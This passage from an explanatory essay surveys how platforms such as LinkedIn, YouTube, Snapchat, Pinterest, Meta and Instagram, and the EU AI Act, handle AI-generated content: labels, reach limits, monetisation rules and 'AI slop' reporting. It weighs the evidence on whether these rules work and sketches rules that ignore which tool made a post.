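| Label everything AI-generated | OnlyFans, Pixabay |
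| Label realistic media that could mislead | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo, YouTube |
| Label work in which AI played a significant part | DeviantArt, Medium, Pixiv |
| Label it voluntarily | Behance, Flickr |
| Nothing, though the platform might add a label | LinkedIn, Pinterest, X, XHamster |

The platforms that wanted labels on realistic media were mostly worried about deception. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv wanted to separate human work from machine work, so their rules also covered images that nobody could mistake for photographs, such as cartoons. Platforms also defined "AI-generated" differently. TikTok included anything that AI had modified, while Pixiv included only work done entirely or mostly by AI.

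Few platforms had rules about quality or payment. Five restricted AI-generated content that was otherwise acceptable, and six limited how people could earn money from it. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit banned earning money from it, according to Gao and colleagues.

The strictest rules came from sites where people go for other people's knowledge or experience. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers, partly because anyone who wanted one could already get it from a model. That objection would apply even to a correct answer. Yelp banned reviews that people had drafted or revised with AI, which would include an honest review that a model helped to write.

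The study relies on what companies published, so it can't show how well they enforced their rules. It also covers only the period before the stricter rules of 2026.

### LinkedIn and YouTube target bad posts

LinkedIn's position is close to the same-harm argument. According to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, the company doesn't want to punish people for using AI, only for posting low-value content without original insight or expertise. Its software looks for generic posts, bot comments and engagement bait. LinkedIn will probably leave a weak post up but may stop it from spreading far beyond the author's immediate network. The manager who posts a model's draft under their own name wouldn't be penalized under this policy, provided the draft contains original insight or expertise.

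On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that slop is hard to define and that users' reports would help the company tune its models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*).

In *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button*, 404 Media expresses surprise that the option doesn't just say that a post seems AI-generated. The wording makes the reports hard to interpret. One person may click the button because a post is empty, another because it sounds like ChatGPT, and LinkedIn gets the same report from both. People also tend to suspect AI when they dislike something, as the experiment with pictures and poems suggested. The reports may therefore be a reasonable measure of what readers dislike but a poor one of whether AI wrote it. If LinkedIn's software learns from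 them, people whose own writing sounds like AI could lose readers.

Storytelling Edge's *LinkedIn declares war on slop* quotes Srinivasan on LinkedIn's plan to test a private notice in authors' analytics when members feel that a post was inauthentic or relied heavily on AI. The notice would at least let writers who had used no AI know that they were suspected.

In July 2025, YouTube announced that repetitive, mass-produced content counts as "inauthentic" and can't earn money, according to PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*. In January 2026, YouTube removed 16 major channels from its payment programme for posting mass-generated videos. In principle, the rule also covers older kinds of mass production, such as channels where a mechanical voice reads Reddit stories.

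Targeting payments makes sense, given what happened in Myanmar after Facebook started paying publishers. But YouTube can refuse to pay for a video and still recommend it to millions of people. The rule also has less effect on operators who make money elsewhere, such as the student in Ouagadougou who used fake coup videos to advertise lessons.

### Snapchat and Pinterest sort by origin

On 31 July 2026, Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* announced that wholly AI-generated videos would no longer be eligible for recommendation on Spotlight, the part of Snapchat that shows people videos from strangers. The same-harm argument can't justify this rule, which excludes even a brilliant animation if it was made entirely with AI but still allows a dull video that somebody filmed.

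Snap's stated reasons were that low-quality, repetitive AI-generated content was becoming more common, and that it wanted people to discover "authentic creativity from real people". The first reason is about quality, with AI origin as a convenient stand-in, but the second would apply even to excellent AI videos.

The rule also fits the argument about supply, because it removes spammers' free chances at an audience for one kind of clip without deleting anything. Deezer did much the same with AI music. Both companies have to identify the content first, though. A spammer could presumably also evade the video rule by adding a few seconds of filmed footage and arguing that the clip was no longer "wholly" AI-generated.

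But Snap had loosened its payment rules in April. *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* (Duong, 2026) found that the company deleted its ban on paying for "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content", along with the policy's only mention of AI tools. So within four months, Snap dropped a written rule about quality and adopted one about origin, perhaps because it found origin easier to define.

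Pinterest lets users limit how much AI-generated content appears in their feeds, according to *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026). When Gao and colleagues collected their data, Pinterest was planning to offer this option for subjects where AI images are common, such as beauty and art. Such a filter can be useful even if AI images aren't harmful. Someone planning to build a kitchen may want pictures of real ones, because an attractive generated kitchen with an impossible cupboard is no use to them. In 2025, only DeviantArt, Medium, Pinterest and Pixiv gave users this kind of control.

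In July 2026, Substack added a similar choice for text, a feature that lets readers run Pangram's detector on posts and comments, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### Meta penalises realistic fakes without a label

Meta's newest rule targets deception. Since 2 December 2026, people who post realistic AI-generated images, video or audio on Facebook or Instagram have had to label them. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), the rule covers content that viewers could reasonably mistake for a real image, video or recording. If Meta detects a post without a required label, it can stop recommending the post, so that only the account's existing followers may see it. Meta can also stop recommending all posts from accounts that repeatedly break the rule.

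The main change is that the labeling requirement now covers still images. Meta's earlier help page required a label on a reel with a realistic AI voiceover but not on any image, however convincing. Creators can restore a post's eligibility by adding the label, or ask for a review if they think Meta made a mistake. Such appeals used to be rare. In 2025, 13 platforms automatically labeled posts as AI-generated, but Gao and colleagues found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people challenge a wrong label.

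Clearly unrealistic content doesn't need a label. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives the example of animated dramas about feuding fruit. The spider that turns into a giraffe would probably be exempt too. The fake French coup would need a label, but the onion post wouldn't because the rule doesn't cover text.

Leaving text out of the rule can be defended, since AI origin is a better reason to doubt a realistic video than to doubt a written claim. But the rule also doesn't cover a genuine photograph of another flood posted as a picture of yesterday's storm.

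Instagram had already introduced a similar rule for whole accounts. In May 2026 it offered a voluntary "AI creator" label and said the label wouldn't affect an account's reach. By the end of August, it was telling accounts that feature an AI-generated person to add an "AI-generated profile" label or lose recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need this label. Instagram explained that people dislike following what seems to be a human and later learning that the person is AI-generated (Android Central's *Is it AI?* quotes the company's post).

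This rule comes close to covering the case of the widow who confides in an account posing as another widow, but it applies only if an AI-generated person appears on the account. An employee who posed as a widow using a stock photograph wouldn't need the label, though Instagram might have other grounds for acting. Bell (2026) notes in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that the rule doesn't affect other kinds of AI slop.

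### Mosseri on authenticity and copying

Explaining these rules in October 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that Instagram doesn't reduce the reach of AI content simply because it is AI. He said its ranking is supposed to show people what they like, "whether or not it's AI", but admitted that it sometimes makes mistakes. He also said that people should know when something was generated with AI. Hutchinson (2026) reports these remarks in *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*.

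Mosseri therefore accepts the same-harm argument for ranking but not for disclosure. The December rule is consistent with this, because Meta doesn't reduce the reach of AI-generated content that carries the required label. The label could still reduce a post's reach indirectly, because if viewers scroll past labeled posts, software that predicts engagement will show such posts to fewer people.

Mosseri was responding partly to an artist who had complained that Instagram let people post AI-generated copies of his work. Mosseri said that banning AI content wasn't practical but that Instagram wanted to stop people from using AI to rip off creators.

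Troll farms filled Facebook pages with other people's popular posts long before AI-generated content became common. But they usually reposted the same text or picture, which software can match against the original. A model can produce a new picture in an artist's style that doesn't match any existing file. A rule against copying may therefore need to be much broader to protect artists as well as it used to, and a broader rule could also catch people who were merely influenced by another artist.

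Meta has also made this kind of imitation easier. According to Hutchinson's August round-up, Instagram had introduced AI remixes of public posts and let users opt out. It had also offered, then removed, a feature for generating images of other people by tagging their profiles.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on disclosure. Under Article 50, companies that supply generative AI must mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obvious art and satire. Professional users who publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

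The exception for text resembles vouching. If a newspaper editor checks a model's article and takes responsibility for it, EU law doesn't require the newspaper to tell readers that a model wrote it. LessWrong's policy is stricter, because a writer who reviews a model's text and agrees with every word still has to mark it.

Article 50's disclosure duties don't cover personal, non-professional use, so someone who generated the onion post as a hobby wouldn't have to disclose that it was AI-generated. Article 50 also doesn't require a social network to label every AI-generated post its users upload, although a network that supplies its own generator has to mark the output. China has gone further. When Gao and colleagues wrote, they described it as the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI-generated content in public online spaces.

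The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output.

Search Engine Journal suspects that the law influenced the timing of Snap's Spotlight announcement two days earlier. That's possible, but it wouldn't explain the content of Snap's rule, since the law requires disclosure and doesn't prevent anyone from recommending AI videos.

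### The same companies supply the tools

In 2025, 17 of the 40 platforms in Gao's study offered their own generative AI tools. LinkedIn had an "enhance your post" button that rewrote users' drafts, but announced its removal on the same day as the slop report. A proofreading feature meant to preserve the writer's voice is replacing it. This is one of the more convincing measures, because LinkedIn is giving up a feature that helped make posts sound alike.

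Snap's rule doesn't apply to videos that people edit or enhance with Snapchat's own AI tools, though these carry an indicator. A filmed video with AI effects isn't wholly AI-generated, so the exemption is less self-serving than it looks. It would be a bigger concern if Snap applied the rule to similar videos edited with a competitor's tools.

Meta has the clearest conflict of interest. In July 2026 it launched Muse Image, an image generator, and previewed Muse Video. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the two would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on Meta's platforms. Meta's disclosure rules let it promote these tools while penalising people who pass off the results as real. A rule like Snapchat's would make the tools much less attractive to people who want to reach strangers.

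Meta may have moved from voluntary to compulsory labels because creators ignored the voluntary label, because users complained, or because of pressure from the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. The Board said in March that Meta must do more about deceptive AI-generated content, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

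### Have the rules changed what people see?

In August 2026, LinkedIn's Srinivasan said that members' views of what the company classifies as AI slop had fallen 40% from a few weeks earlier. More than a million people had used the report option in its first two weeks, fewer than one in a thousand of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users.

A 40% fall is large but hard to interpret, because LinkedIn's software decides which posts count as slop and the company was changing that software at the time. Views of those posts should also fall almost automatically once LinkedIn shows them to fewer people. The figure doesn't show whether better posts replaced them or whether slop that the software misses became more common. LinkedIn could find out whether feeds improved by keeping the old ranking for a random group of members and asking both them and members with the new ranking to rate their feeds.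 TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* reports that its writer still found plenty of slop, though one person's feed is also weak evidence.

Stack Overflow ran a better test of a much smaller measure, a banner reminding some users of its ban on AI-generated content. According to the announcement that Gao and colleagues quote, fewer posts in that group were flagged as AI-generated, and the banner had no significant effect on the number of answers. Some users may have become better at hiding AI use.

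There seem to be no comparable results for Snapchat's exclusion, Pinterest's filter or YouTube's payment rule. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how many posts are labeled and how often the labels appear on people's screens, but these counts don't show whether anyone noticed a label or was less likely to be fooled.

Meta's December rule is too new to have measurable effects, and Harrison Dupré doubts that the company will enforce it well. Her outlet, Futurism, had found realistic AI videos of child abuse that Meta failed to remove. If Meta isn't enforcing its existing rules against material like that, adding a rule about labels won't fix the problem.

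### What would a rule that ignores the tool look like?

A platform that accepted the same-harm argument could adopt a few rules without ever asking whether AI made a post:

- Give each account a fixed number of chances a day to reach strangers.
- Refuse to pay for repetitive videos, as YouTube does.
- Give less weight to comments and likes that a post begged for.
- Forbid people from presenting invented events or experiences as real.

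Limiting how many clips the platform tests per account would directly counter spammers who post until something spreads. Suppose again that each clip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking off. An account that gets 1,000 clips tested in a day has a 63% chance of at least one hit. If the platform tests only five clips per account a day, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Most people post fewer than five clips a day, so the limit wouldn't affect them.

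The rule against invented experiences would cover the two onion posts, the fake kettle review and the flood photograph with the false caption. Meta's label rule covers none of these. The rule against invented experiences would not apply to the chemotherapy patient who asked a model to fix her grammar, because her illness is real.

However, an operator with 200 accounts could have five clips tested on each and get back to 1,000 chances. The platform would then have to check how many people ran the accounts. This check still doesn't depend on who or what made the clips, but it goes well beyond judging posts by their content.

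Deception is also harder to detect than AI origin. A watermark can quickly show that a model generated a video, but no similar check can show whether a grandmother the video presents as real ever existed. Even a platform concerned only with deception might reasonably treat AI origin as a sign that a video needs checking.

Neutral rules would also not help people who want human work. Illustrators on Pixiv lost attention to AI images that were not deceptive and often not bad. A platform could rank everything by the same standard and still offer a filter like Pinterest's for people who prefer human illustrations. It would then need to identify which pictures were AI-generated, even though it ignored this when ranking them.
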